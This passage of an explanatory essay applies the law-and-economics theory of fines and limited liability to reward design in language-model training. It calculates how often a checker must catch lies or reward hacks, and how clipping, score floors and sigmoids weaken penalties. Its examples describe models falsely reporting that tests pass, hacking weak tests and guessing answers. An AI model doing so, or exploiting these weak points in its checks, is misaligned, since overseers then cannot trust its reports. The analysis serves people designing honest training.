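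With senior debt, the lender gets the 300 back whatever happens, so it charges no interest. The owner keeps 200 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one, so care is worth 20 to them and they take it. If the debt is junior, victims are paid first after an accident and the lender gets nothing. The lender then asks for 333 instead of 300 to cover the one-in-ten chance of losing the loan. The owner now has only 167 to lose, so care is worth 16.70 to them and they don't take it.

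| Financing | Owed to the lender | Owner's loss in an accident | Value of care, which costs 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow 300, lender paid first | 300 | 200 | 20 |
| Borrow 300, victims paid first | 333 | 167 | 16.70 |
| Borrow 300, lender liable for unpaid harm | 389 | 111 | 11.10 |
| Borrow 500, lender paid first | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Making the lender liable for whatever the owner cannot pay reduces care even more, because the lender charges for that risk too. But if the law allows more than 300 of senior debt, the owner will borrow more. By borrowing 500 and spending or hiding the extra 200, the owner can leave nothing for a victim to take and have no reason to be careful.

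Che and Spier propose a limit on senior debt. In the example, the owner could borrow 300 with the lender paid first, and any debt above that would rank behind victims. The owner would then borrow that much and take care. The right limit here is clearly the price of the medallion, but a legislature would have to find the equivalent for every kind of business, which is much harder. Victims of the accidents that still happen would also recover less under this rule, 200 compared with 500 if they were paid before the lender.

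The choice of remedy depends largely on whether the lender can monitor the borrower. Bebchuk and Fried, whom Che and Spier discuss, argued that lenders who rank behind victims will monitor borrowers more closely and so make them more careful. In the taxi example, the lender can only charge more for the loan. If the lender could check the owner's precautions and refuse to lend without them, it would have a reason to do so under either of the rules in the middle of the table.

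### Safety regulation

A regulator can order precautions before an accident happens and make them a condition of operating. An inspector who finds that a plant lacks a safety valve can keep the plant closed without collecting any money from its owner. This deals directly with injurers who take too little care because they have little to lose. But the regulator has to know which precautions are worth their cost and be able to check that they have been taken.

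Regulation does not stop people from taking on too much risky activity. If a regulator makes the injurer with 30,000 spend the efficient 3,219 on care, the injurer's expected liability is 2% of 30,000, or 600. Their total cost is 3,819, so they still go ahead with an activity worth 4,000 to them, even though its full cost is 5,219.

| Rule for an injurer with assets of 30,000 | Care | Accident probability | Goes ahead if benefit exceeds |
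|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | 811 | 6.7% | 2,811 |
| Compulsory insurance, care observed | 3,219 | 2% | 5,219 |
| Compulsory insurance, care not observed | 321 | 8.5% | 8,838 |
| Safety regulation and strict liability | 3,219 | 2% | 3,819 |

Shavell suggested in 1986 that a combination of policies would probably work best. In the example, if a regulator enforces the efficient level of care, an insurer no longer needs to observe it and can charge a premium based on an accident probability of 2%. The injurer would then take the right precautions and go ahead with the activity only if the benefit exceeded 5,219.

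### Why the fine comes before prison

No fine can deter the earlier offender who gains 500 and owns only 400, but prison gives the state something else to take. In their 1984 article, Polinsky and Shavell add it to the condition for deterrence:

g < q × (f + a × t)

Here t is the time in prison, and a is the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the offender as one unit of that time. Suppose a day in prison is as bad as losing 100, and the state catches half of all offences. The total sanction must then exceed 1,000, so a fine of 400 must be combined with more than six days in prison. Without a fine, the prison term would have to be more than ten days.

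The two sentences deter the same people, but the one with more prison time costs society more. A fine only transfers money, while each day in prison makes the offender worse off by 100 and also costs the public money. If the public pays 150 a day, replacing the 400 fine with four more days in prison costs society an extra 1,000 per imprisoned offender. Some offenders will always be imprisoned, because a few people gain enough from the offense to commit it under either sentence.

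The general argument works the same way. Suppose a state sends offenders to prison but leaves them with some of their money. It could shorten the sentence slightly and raise the fine to compensate. The same people would offend, and the state would spend less on prisons. The state should therefore take everything an offender owns before it adds any time in prison. Polinsky and Shavell assume that fines cost nothing to impose. They acknowledge that this is not literally true, but say that fines are much cheaper than prison, which is what matters here.

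Once an offender's money runs out, the state should add prison only if the extra deterrence is worth the cost. The best policy with fines alone leaves some harmful offences undeterred, whereas adding prison can make it worthwhile to deter a few people whose gains exceed the harm they would do, because each person deterred is one fewer to keep in prison. Longer sentences raise the cost of each prisoner but can reduce the number of prisoners by enough to save money overall.

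Prison has limits as well. For simplicity, Polinsky and Shavell ignore the maximum length of a prison sentence, but nobody can serve more than a lifetime. A company cannot go to prison, although its managers can.

### Small firms in hazardous industries

If companies respond to liability by moving dangerous work into firms with few assets, the number of such firms should rise when liability becomes stricter. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in industries where workers may become ill many years after exposure to a hazard, which gives companies time to arrange their assets before anyone sues. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies handing risky activities to small ones. In a later book chapter, Ringleb and Wiggins connect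 the change to new liability rules in the early 1970s.

The number of small firms is indirect evidence, because new firms can enter an industry for many reasons. Later studies have not agreed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states with different liability laws for pollution and found that strict liability made unintended releases less frequent and less severe. It also found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Che and Spier also cite a 2002 study by Brooks, which found that greater liability had made the oil industry more vertically integrated overall. If oil companies were mainly concerned with avoiding liability, one would expect them to hand more work to outsiders.

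### Bonds for oil and gas producers in Texas

Texas provides better evidence because the state changed its rule on a known date. A 2001 law required oil and gas producers to buy cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to study the law's effects. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based their premiums on a firm's ability to pay for environmental damage and on its safety record. The law therefore resembled compulsory insurance in which insurers can at least partly observe how much care a firm takes.

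Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had a bond with the output of firms that did not yet need one. Among the smallest 80% of firms, having to post a bond reduced oil and gas output by about 5%. Output did not drop in this way at licence renewal in the three years before the change or the three years after it.

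The share of firms leaving the industry rose by five to seven percentage points, from about 10%. Most firms that left were very small. In the smallest fifth, where annual revenue was below about $27,000, the exit rate rose from 17% the year before the change to 28% in the year of the change. In the largest fifth, it stayed at 7%.

Firms that left after the requirement took effect also left behind fewer orphan wells, which are wells whose owners have gone without plugging them. The number of orphan wells per lease among departing firms fell by 65%, and by 76% among the smallest 80% of firms. Statewide, departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the requirement and about three afterwards.

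The evidence on accidents is less precise. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23% after the legislature passed the law in June 2001, before any firm had to post the new bond, but this estimate is only just distinguishable from no change. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so these figures cover the whole state and do not show whether small firms were responsible for the fall.

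These improvements came partly from firms taking more care and partly from the worst firms leaving, and the overall figures do not separate the two. Production mostly moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. Stopping it would then be a gain under Shavell's model, which predicts that poorer injurers will engage in too much risky activity. It is harder to know how many of the small firms that left could have operated safely but could not get affordable cover.

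### Parent companies and pollution

The Texas law made small firms responsible for more of the harm they might cause, but a 1998 United States Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, made parent companies responsible for less of the harm their subsidiaries cause. The federal Superfund law requires polluters to pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for the worst ones. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to recover the money from its parent. Some federal appeals courts had allowed this whenever the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court limited it to cases in which the parent had itself helped to run the polluting plant.

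Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the decision gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where the courts had already used a narrow test. They followed 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that use the same chemicals, so a national change in a company's policy or in a chemical's use should not affect the result.

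Over the five years after the decision, ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parent companies had gained protection, relative to the other plants. Changes to production that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15% to 17%, while output and employment did not change measurably. In terms of Shavell's model, companies took less care but did not increase their activity. Akey and Appel suggest that activity stayed the same because the costs of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution are often fixed, and so do not affect how much a plant produces.

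The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts. This supports the liability explanation, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Pollution also rose more when the parent itself was close to financial distress. Such companies may have cut spending on prevention because they needed the cash, and the Supreme Court decision had made those cuts safer.

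The rise of 5% to 9% is much smaller than the falls in Texas, but the two legal changes were different. Bestfoods removed one possible source of payment and left the subsidiary liable, whereas the Texas law required small producers to find cover before renewing their licences.

### Fines in the laboratory

Neither study can separate the effect of a larger penalty from that of a more likely one. An experimenter can easily do this by paying people for successful lies and setting both the fine and the share of lies caught. But participants can rarely lose more than the experimenter has given them, so laboratory experiments on fines have limited liability built in.

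Suppose participants receive 10 for turning up and can gain another 5 by lying. If the experimenter takes everything from those caught, a caught liar loses 15. At a detection rate of 10%, the expected loss is 1.50, so a risk-neutral participant who cares only about money will lie. To deter that participant, the experimenter would have to catch more than a third of lies. The experiment therefore cannot test Becker's proposal for very large and very rare fines unless the gain from lying is tiny. If many participants still tell the truth at a detection rate of 10%, something other than the expected fine is keeping them honest, such as a dislike of lying or an exaggerated fear of being caught.

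The same limit applies in experiments on accidents. Participants with 10 to lose are judgment-proof for any harm above 10, even if the experimenter didn't intend to study limited liability. To measure its effect, the experimenter also needs a group who can pay in full, which means giving them more money or keeping the harm small.

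## Calculating the penalty that honest answers need in training

Trainers, like experimenters who pay people for successful lies, set the payoffs themselves, so they can work out in advance how many lies they must catch.

Suppose the trainer gives each outcome a fixed reward:

- an honest answer earns h (which here stands for honesty, not harm);
- a lie that the checker misses earns u;
- a lie that the checker catches earns −F.

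If the checker catches a share q of lies, the average lie earns (1 − q) × u − q × F. Honesty earns more than this when

q > (u − h) / (u + F)

The top of the fraction is what a successful lie gains over an honest answer, and the bottom is what a lie loses if the checker catches it. In Becker's condition, g < q × f, the gain g would be u − h and the fine f would be u + F, which includes u because a caught lie forfeits its reward. Certain detection therefore works in training whenever a caught lie scores below h.

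The model does not have to do this calculation, because the update does it. If a mean-centred group of n answers contains k lies, a formula from Bottman and Oblomkov gives the average advantage of a lie as

((n − k) / n) × (average reward of a lie − h)

The first factor is positive whenever the group contains at least one honest answer, so the second factor determines the direction of the push. The number of lies in the group affects only its strength.

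### A coding model that reports on its own tests

A coding model has failed to make a program pass its tests. It earns 1 if it falsely reports that the tests pass and 0.2 if it honestly reports the failure. The table shows how many false reports the checker must catch before honesty earns more.

| Penalty F | Detection needed | Detection needed with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 82% |
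| 1 | 40% | 46% |
| 3 | 20% | 28% |
| 7 | 10% | 19% |
| 15 | 5% | 14.5% |

The middle column assumes that the checker never flags an honest report by mistake. If it wrongly gives the penalty to a share e of honest reports, honesty earns less, and the condition becomes

q × (u + F) > (u − h) + e × (h + F)

If the checker never flags honest reports, raising the penalty from 7 to 15 halves the detection rate needed. If it flags 10% of honest reports, the same increase lowers the rate needed only from 19% to 14.5%. No penalty can lower it to 10%, because the checker must flag lies more often than it flags honest reports.

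The effort of lying matters too. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for an AI system that submits reports to an auditor, and includes the cost of producing each kind of report. If a convincing false report takes more work than an honest one, the auditor can catch fewer lies and still make honesty pay. (The published inequality has the two costs the wrong way round.)

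### Trading detection for a larger penalty

Becker's trade-off between detection and fines also applies to training. A trainer who halves q can compensate by doubling u + F, the total loss from a caught lie. In the example, a 20% chance of losing 4 gives the same average loss as a 10% chance of losing 8.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, proved a general version of this for GRPO with mean-centring. They studied reward hacking, in which a model passes a weak test without solving the task. A stronger test can expose the hack but takes more resources to run. With the model and its sampled answers held fixed, the average update depends on an audit scheme only through the chance of auditing each hack multiplied by the amount the audit takes off that hack's reward.

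Their payoffs fit the formula for q, with a hack in place of a lie and an ordinary failure in place of an honest answer. In one environment, an undetected hack earned 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a caught hack −2.5. In the other, the payoffs were 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8. Both environments need a detection rate of 50%, because the researchers made the gain from an undetected hack equal to the loss from a caught one, relative to an ordinary failure. Random audits of 33% and 28% fell short of that rate and did not stop the hacking.

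In the second environment, they also tried a penalty of 5.94, which lowers the detection rate needed to 14%, and auditing 28% of answers was then enough. They chose 5.94 so that auditing 28% of answers would have the same average effect as auditing all of them with the original penalty. The larger penalty lowers the reward by 7.14, from 1.2 to −5.94, and a 28% chance of that loss averages 2, the same as the drop from 1.2 to −0.8 under the original penalty.

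Moya, Thornley and Lin reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). Their correction from partial audits makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely, provided that it outweighs the ordinary reward's pressure towards errors.

When a penalty is large but rarely applied, most training updates can favor lying even though lies earn less than honest reports on average. Suppose the checker catches only 1% of the coding model's false reports. A penalty of 80 then satisfies the formula, because a lie earns 0.19 on average and an honest report earns 0.2. But if a group contains four lies and four honest reports, the checker has a 96% chance of catching none of the lies, and the update then makes lying more likely. The few groups in which a lie is penalized have to undo the effect of all the others. With a penalty of 1 and detection just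 above 40%, the checker misses all four lies in only about 13% of such groups. This may help explain why, in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), frequent small penalties did better than rare large ones with the same q × F.

### Shifting and scaling the payoffs

Adding the same number to every reward leaves every advantage unchanged under mean-centring, because the group's average rises by the same amount. With a penalty of 1, the coding model's rewards are 1 for an undetected lie, 0.2 for honesty and −1 for a caught lie. Adding 1 turns them into 2, 1.2 and 0. The checker must still catch 40% of false reports, even though none of the rewards is now negative.

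The trainer has to add the same number to the reward for every possible outcome. The environments that Li and colleagues used also gave malformed answers a reward of 0. If a trainer raised the coding model's three rewards by 1 but left malformed answers at 0, a caught lie would no longer score worse than a malformed answer.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the required detection unchanged, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. It does change the size of the advantages, and so the strength of each update. Standardization, however, can move the threshold because it rescales some groups more than others.

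Whether a reward of −1 is harsh or lenient depends on the other rewards. A trainer is limited by how far the reward for a caught lie can be set below the reward for an undetected one, relative to the gap between the rewards for an undetected lie and an honest answer. This maximum drop corresponds to an offender's wealth, except that penalties don't use it up. A court that takes 1,000 from someone who has only 1,000 can collect nothing for their next offence, whereas a trainer can give −F for every lie it catches.

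Suppose the training software accepts only rewards between −1 and 1, and the checker catches just over 10% of false reports. The trainer needs rewards of 1 for an undetected false report, 0.2 for admitting failure and −7 for a detected false report, but −7 is out of range. Dividing all three by 4 and adding 0.75 gives 1, 0.8 and −1, which are all within range. A state cannot do this, because it cannot shrink an offender's gain to match their wealth. However, the rescaling weakens the model's incentive to fix the program. If a program that really passes its tests earns 1, the original rewards gave the model 0.8 more for fixing the program than for admitting failure, and the new ones give it only 0.2 more.

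### Penalizing wrong answers

Many trainers have an answer key but no checker for lies. They can penalize every wrong answer, and the size of the penalty then determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right earns c − λ × (1 − c) on average by giving it. Answering beats abstaining when

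c > λ / (1 + λ)

The rule goes back to a 1970 article by C. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, setting the confidence threshold first and calculating the penalty from it. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 75% this gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

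| Largest λ available | Highest confidence threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

This is the earlier condition with a correct answer in place of an undetected lie, abstention in place of honesty, and the chance of being wrong in place of q.

A tiny penalty is enough to discourage a blind guess. Kalai and colleagues asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a one-in-365 chance of being right, so any penalty above 1/364 would have made "I don't know" the better answer. Larger penalties are needed to discourage answers that are probably right but not certain. A trainer who can set λ no higher than 1 can discourage answers with a 40% chance of being right, but not those with an 80% chance.

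With no penalty, a guess never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language model tests gave no credit for "I don't know". In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also argue that grading models on accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing. Some exams for people do penalize errors, as the American SAT once did, and candidates are told this in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to state the threshold in the question, because otherwise a model has no information about how cautious its answers should be.

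The rule penalizes guessing, which is not always lying. If λ is 3, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, but a wrong answer from it would be a mistake, not a lie. A model that knows the answer can also lie by saying "I don't know", which earns 0 whether or not it is true, and the answer key will not reveal the lie.

The rule also depends on the model being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Bottman and Oblomkov used a model that was right on 70.1% of the grade-school maths problems it answered. If it could not tell which ones it would get right, every answer would have the same 70.1% chance of being correct, and the model would do best to abstain on every problem once λ exceeded about 2.3. A trainer who set λ to 3 in the hope of 75% accuracy would over-deter the model so much that it gave no answers.

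A trainer can apply the same rule without negative rewards. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and something in between for a safe fallback, such as abstaining, restoring a database to its earlier state or handing the task to another model. If the fallback earns 0.9, trying the task is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 90%. Adding 9 to each of the rewards for λ = 9 and dividing by 10 gives the same values. The limits in the table therefore apply only if the trainer keeps the reward for a correct answer at 1 and the reward for abstaining at 0.

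*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward for abstaining at 0 and shrinks the other two. For a threshold of t, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t, so the penalty never exceeds 1. This weakens the training signal. If the threshold is 90% and a model has a 95% chance of being right, answering earns on average 0.5 more than abstaining under the original rewards, but only 0.05 more after the change. The paper therefore starts training with the full rewards and shrinks them gradually.

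### Penalties that arrive late

A model working as an agent takes many steps, and it may keep earning rewards between telling a lie and receiving the penalty. Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives H steps later by γ^H, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for 37% of its stated size.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large a penalty must be to make up for this. They give the example of a car that is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The car has not hit anyone yet, but nothing the driver does now can prevent it. Their calculation uses the following:

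- H, the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the violation;
- r_max and r_min, the highest and lowest rewards the agent can ordinarily earn in one step;
- F, a penalty that the agent receives at every step, for ever, after the violation.

An agent that takes the unsafe course earns at most r_max for H steps and then −F at each step from then on. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step. Comparing the discounted totals shows that the safe course is always better if

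F > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

For a single answer, solving the condition for F gives F > (u − h) / q − u. Thomas and colleagues' formula is the same, with r_max in place of u, r_min in place of h and γ^H in place of q. They assume that the penalty always arrives, but a delay of 100 steps weakens it as much as catching only 37% of lies would. If the checker also misses some violations, and the agent can go on earning r_max after those, q × γ^H replaces q in the first formula.

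The next table uses γ = 0.99 and ordinary rewards between 0 and 1. The last column converts the endless series of penalties into a single penalty at the time of the violation.

| Delay in steps | Share of the penalty that counts | F needed at every step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 151 | 15,100 |

The required loss, r_max + F, doubles with about every 69 steps of delay, so even a high cap on penalties soon becomes too low. In their experiments with simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues used a horizon of 10 steps, which is too short for the delay to make much difference.

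The bound is cautious because it compares the best possible rewards on the unsafe course with the worst possible rewards on the safe one, so a smaller penalty is often enough. The problem also disappears if the trainer gives the whole task a single undiscounted score, as long as the checker finds the lie before that score is used in an update. If the checker finds it later, the model has already learned from the reward it got while the lie was undetected.

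### Penalties for long tasks without discounting

Longer tasks can need larger penalties even when the trainer does not discount, because they can put more reward at stake. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks that end either safely or in an unsafe state. In its simplest example, an agent loses 1 for every step it takes. The safe route takes two steps, so the agent loses 2, while the unsafe route takes one step. If the penalty for ending unsafely is only 1, the agent does best to fail quickly. The penalty has to exceed 2 before the safe route is better.

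Their general formula is called the Minmax penalty. It uses two properties of the task:

- D, the largest number of steps the agent can take on average to finish, from any starting point and by any way of acting that does eventually finish;
- K, a measure of how much the agent's choices affect safety. For any two ways of acting, take the starting point where their chances of ending safely differ most. K is the smallest such difference among all the pairs.

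The agent's best course is also the safest one available if the penalty for an unsafe ending is greater than

(R_max − R_min) × D / K

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards for a step. (The unsafe ending must also score below R_min.) The top of the formula is the most that the agent could gain over the whole task by being unsafe. K plays the part of q, since it is the least by which a safer course reduces the chance of the penalty. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and the task can last 50 steps, a penalty above 50 is enough when K is 1. If the agent's choices change the chance of a safe ending by as little as 10%, the formula asks for 500.

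In the two-route example, the formula gives exactly 2. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is large enough whatever the ordinary rewards are, though a smaller one can sometimes work. If the safe route were the shorter one, the agent would take it without any extra penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that any smaller penalty will fail is therefore too strong.

The two-route example also shows that adding a constant is no longer harmless when the trainer adds it at every step. With a penalty of 1, the safe route scores −2 in total and the unsafe route −1. Adding 2 to each step's reward raises the safe route to 2 but the unsafe route only to 1, because the safe route has more steps. The agent now prefers the safe route, although the gap between the rewards for an ordinary step and for failing is the same.

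A cap on the penalty therefore limits how long a task can be for the formula to guarantee safety. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1 and K is 1, a penalty capped at 10 guarantees safety only for tasks of fewer than 10 steps. But a language model often receives a single score at the end of a task, and then the length matters much less. If that score lies between 0 and 1, the model can gain at most 1 by acting unsafely, however many steps it takes, so any penalty above 1 / K is enough.

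The formula applies only when an unsafe state ends the task, so a trainer using it to penalize lies would have to end the task as soon as the checker caught one. D and K are also hard to calculate for a large task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead have the software estimate the penalty during training, from the gap between the highest and lowest total rewards it has predicted so far. They avoid choosing an enormous penalty because one much larger than necessary slows learning.

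## Finding where clipping and bounded scales cap the penalty

A trainer who has worked out the right penalty still has to check that it reaches the model in full. A grader scores the answer, then software combines the scores, caps them, turns them into advantages and limits the size of the update, and any of these steps can shrink the penalty.

### Clipping in Atari games

The best-known case of reward clipping is the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that DeepMind researchers published in 2015. It learned to play a varied set of Atari games with the same settings for every game. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger updates, so settings that suit one game can fail in another. DQN therefore treated any reward above 1 as 1 and any reward below −1 as −1.

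Clipping made training more stable, but it also changed what the program learned to do, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. When most rewards fall outside the clipping range, the program learns to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of bowling, where a strike earns no more than knocking down a single pin.

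Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues say in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that clipping "radically changes the agent objective". Clipping works well when the number of rewards is a good guide to the score, but can lead to poor play otherwise. They replaced clipping and several other Atari-specific settings with adaptive methods, including PopArt, which rescales rewards. The program remained competitive across 57 games, so clipping is not the only way to keep training stable.

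Clipping limits large losses in the same way as the large gains in these examples. If the reward is −1 for a small mistake and −100 for a disaster, a program whose rewards are clipped at −1 receives −1 for either.

### A penalty of 20 and a clip at 1

Suppose the reward is 1 for a successful lie, 0 for honesty and −20 for a caught lie. By the earlier formula, honesty has the higher expected reward if the checker catches more than 1/21 of lies, or about 4.8%. If the software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a caught lie gets only −1, and the checker has to catch more than half of lies.

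A checker that catches 10% of lies is good enough without the clip, because a lie then earns −1.1 on average. With the clip, a lie earns 0.8 on average, so training favours lying.

The trainer can avoid this by dividing every reward by 20 before clipping. The three rewards become 0.05, 0 and −1, which all fit within the range, and the required detection rate stays at 4.8%. As before, shrinking all the rewards weakens the updates.

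Many reward functions add a penalty to a separate reward for finishing the task, so it also matters whether the software clips before or after adding them. Suppose a lie earns the task reward of 1 even when the checker catches it, and the checker adds −21, for a total of −20. If the software clips the total, a caught lie earns −1, as before. But if it clips the penalty to −1 and then adds the task reward, a caught lie earns 0, the same as honesty. With a detection rate of q, a lie then earns 1 − q on average, which is never less than 0, so honesty never earns more.

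| What the software does | Undetected lie | Honest answer | Caught lie | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | −20 | 4.8% |
| Clips the total to ±10 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 9.1% |
| Clips the total to ±1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Divides by 20, then clips to ±1 | 0.05 | 0 | −1 | 4.8% |
| Clips the penalty to −1, then adds the task reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | No rate is enough |

The last row is like the standard model of fines, in which the offender keeps the gain. A fine that only equals the gain cannot deter, even if the state catches everyone. If the trainer withholds the task reward when a lie is caught, the model receives a reward of −1 for that lie, and the detection rate required for deterrence falls to 50%.

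Some trainers calculate the limits from the rewards instead of fixing them in advance. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for medical answers with limits set at two standard deviations either side of the average. They wanted to remove extreme values while keeping more of the useful variation than a fixed clip would.

Limits of this kind reduce rare penalties the most. If one answer in 100 is a caught lie scored at −20 and the rest score 0, the lower limit is about −4.2. If only one answer in 1,000 is a caught lie, the limit is about −1.3, because a single bad score adds little to the spread. The limit therefore removes most of the penalty when detection is rare, which is when Becker's trade-off requires a large one.

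### Graders with a lowest score

Many graders use a fixed scale, which can also cap a penalty before any software clips it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes PatientSafetyBench, a test of 466 patient questions in which a language model rates the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. An answer that fully complies with an unsafe request gets a 5, and the judge cannot record anything worse.

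Suppose a trainer uses a five-point scale directly as the reward, with 5 as the best score. To make lying as unattractive as possible, the trainer would give an undetected lie 5, an honest answer 4 and a caught lie 1. An undetected lie would then score one point more than an honest answer and four points more than a caught lie, so the checker would still have to catch more than a quarter of lies for honesty to score higher on average. A ten-point scale lowers the share that must be caught to 11%, and a hundred-point scale lowers it to about 1%.

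The trainer can get around the limit by converting the lowest score into a reward of −20. But if the grader also gives that score to merely useless answers, they will receive the same penalty as lies.

### Rubrics with a floor

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. If some weights are negative, the total can fall below zero. Some rubrics raise any negative total to zero, so once an answer reaches that floor, further false statements do not lower its reward.

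HealthBench, a test of medical answers, may cap the penalty for a bad response, but papers disagree about how its scores are clipped. It grades 5,000 conversations on physician-written criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes clipping each response's score to between 0 and 1. But according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, the official rule allows a conversation to score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations. *OPD Before RL* (2026) also says that HealthBench scores can be negative, and *InclusionMed* (2026) describes clipping only the final average for a related test, HealthBench Professional.

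The difference matters if a trainer uses the scores as rewards. Suppose an answer earns 12 of a rubric's 20 points for good content, and each false statement in it triggers a separate criterion worth −8 points.

| False statements | Score without a floor | Score with a floor at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

Without a floor, every false statement lowers the reward by 0.4, but with one, the second lowers it by only 0.2 and the third doesn't lower it at all. Similarly, a fine that already takes everything a polluter owns gives it no reason to avoid doing more damage. If every answer in a group is at the floor, all the advantages are zero, so training on that group doesn't favor an answer with two false statements over one with ten.

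Trainers sometimes add such a floor to HealthBench. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) train models on its criteria but clip each response's rubric score to between 0 and 1. They add a second reward, worth up to 0.3, for including facts that another model can use to answer questions about the case. An answer with a rubric score of 0 can therefore earn a positive reward, no matter how many more false statements it contains.

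A floor can also remove the reason to abstain. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which an omission adds no points and an error subtracts half as many points as a correct item adds. An answer that meets one of seven criteria and gets two wrong already scores zero, and it stays at zero whether it omits the other four or gets them all wrong. The rubric is for evaluation, but a model trained on it would have no reason to admit that it did not know those four items.

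*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, uses a veto instead. One confirmed violation cancels the credit for the final answer and for everything good in the response. The penalty equals the credit the response would otherwise have earned, so a response with no credit loses nothing. A caught lie scores 0. If an undetected lie earns 1 and an honest answer earns 0.5, the checker has to catch more than half of lies for honesty to score higher on average. If honesty earns 0, no detection rate can achieve this.

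Capping the points a rubric awards can make its penalties more effective. Xu and colleagues cap the points for important but non-essential content to stop models from padding their answers. Without the cap, a model could offset the penalty for a false statement by adding more correct but non-essential ones.

### Squeezing rewards into a fixed range

Some trainers use a smooth curve instead of a sudden cut-off. A common choice is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply it to the difference between an answer's score and the score of a reference answer from the model before reinforcement learning. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference, so the reward for a caught lie can't fall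 below zero.

If the reference is an honest answer with a score of 0, the sigmoid turns the rewards of 1 for a successful lie, 0 for an honest answer and −20 for a caught lie into about 0.73, 0.5 and 0. The checker then has to catch 31.6% of lies for honesty to score as well as lying on average. With a penalty of 5, it would have to catch 31.9%, so raising the penalty to 20 lowers the required rate by only 0.3 percentage points. If the reference is a successful lie with a score of 1, the required rate rises to 46%.

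Other curves do not cap the penalty. Dann and Thangarajah describe a square-root curve by Pohlen and colleagues, which shrinks large rewards but has no maximum, so a trainer can compensate with a larger penalty. Pohlen and colleagues used it on predicted totals of future reward, but the next table shows it applied directly to the reward for a single answer. The log-sigmoid, which Fu and colleagues tested, limits high scores but leaves very low ones almost unchanged.

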